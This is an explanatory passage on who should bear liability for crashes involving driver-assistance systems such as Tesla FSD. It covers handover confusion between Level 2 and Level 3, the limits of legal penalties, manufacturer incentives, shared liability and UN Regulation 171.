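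Carmakers have a serious argument for keeping responsibility with the driver, which is that it can prevent dangerous confusion about who must watch the road. Tesla calls the division of roles the core of FSD's safety philosophy. A Level 2 driver must always watch the road, whereas at Level 3 that duty can shift between the driver and the car during a trip, and a driver who is wrong about who has it may leave nobody in charge.

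Legal penalties can also encourage drivers to take care. In the earlier model, where a driver weighs effort against risk, doubling the driver's loss from a crash halves the miss probability. Most drivers already have good reason to avoid a crash that would hurt them, so these penalties should matter most for protecting people outside the car.

Legal penalties can change only what drivers choose to do. They may deter a driver from using a phone, but they can't prevent the vigilance decrement or help a driver who is watching the road notice that the car has failed to detect an obstacle. An engineer at the British testing organisation Thatcham Research told WardsAuto that coming "back into the loop after long periods of reduced engagement is difficult", whatever the driver's legal duties.

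Putting all the responsibility on the driver may also weaken the manufacturer's incentives. Only the manufacturer can improve the software, make driver monitoring stricter or restrict where the system works. Stricter monitoring annoys customers, and a company that pays nothing for crashes has less reason to add it. Shared liability, as in Benavides, gives both the driver and the manufacturer a reason to prevent crashes.

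Neither kind of liability helps a driver correct an error that leaves almost no time to react, such as a sudden swing into the opposing lane. UN Regulation 171's requirement that the system remain controllable is meant to prevent such errors, but it does so only if the manufacturer or the authority finds them before approval.
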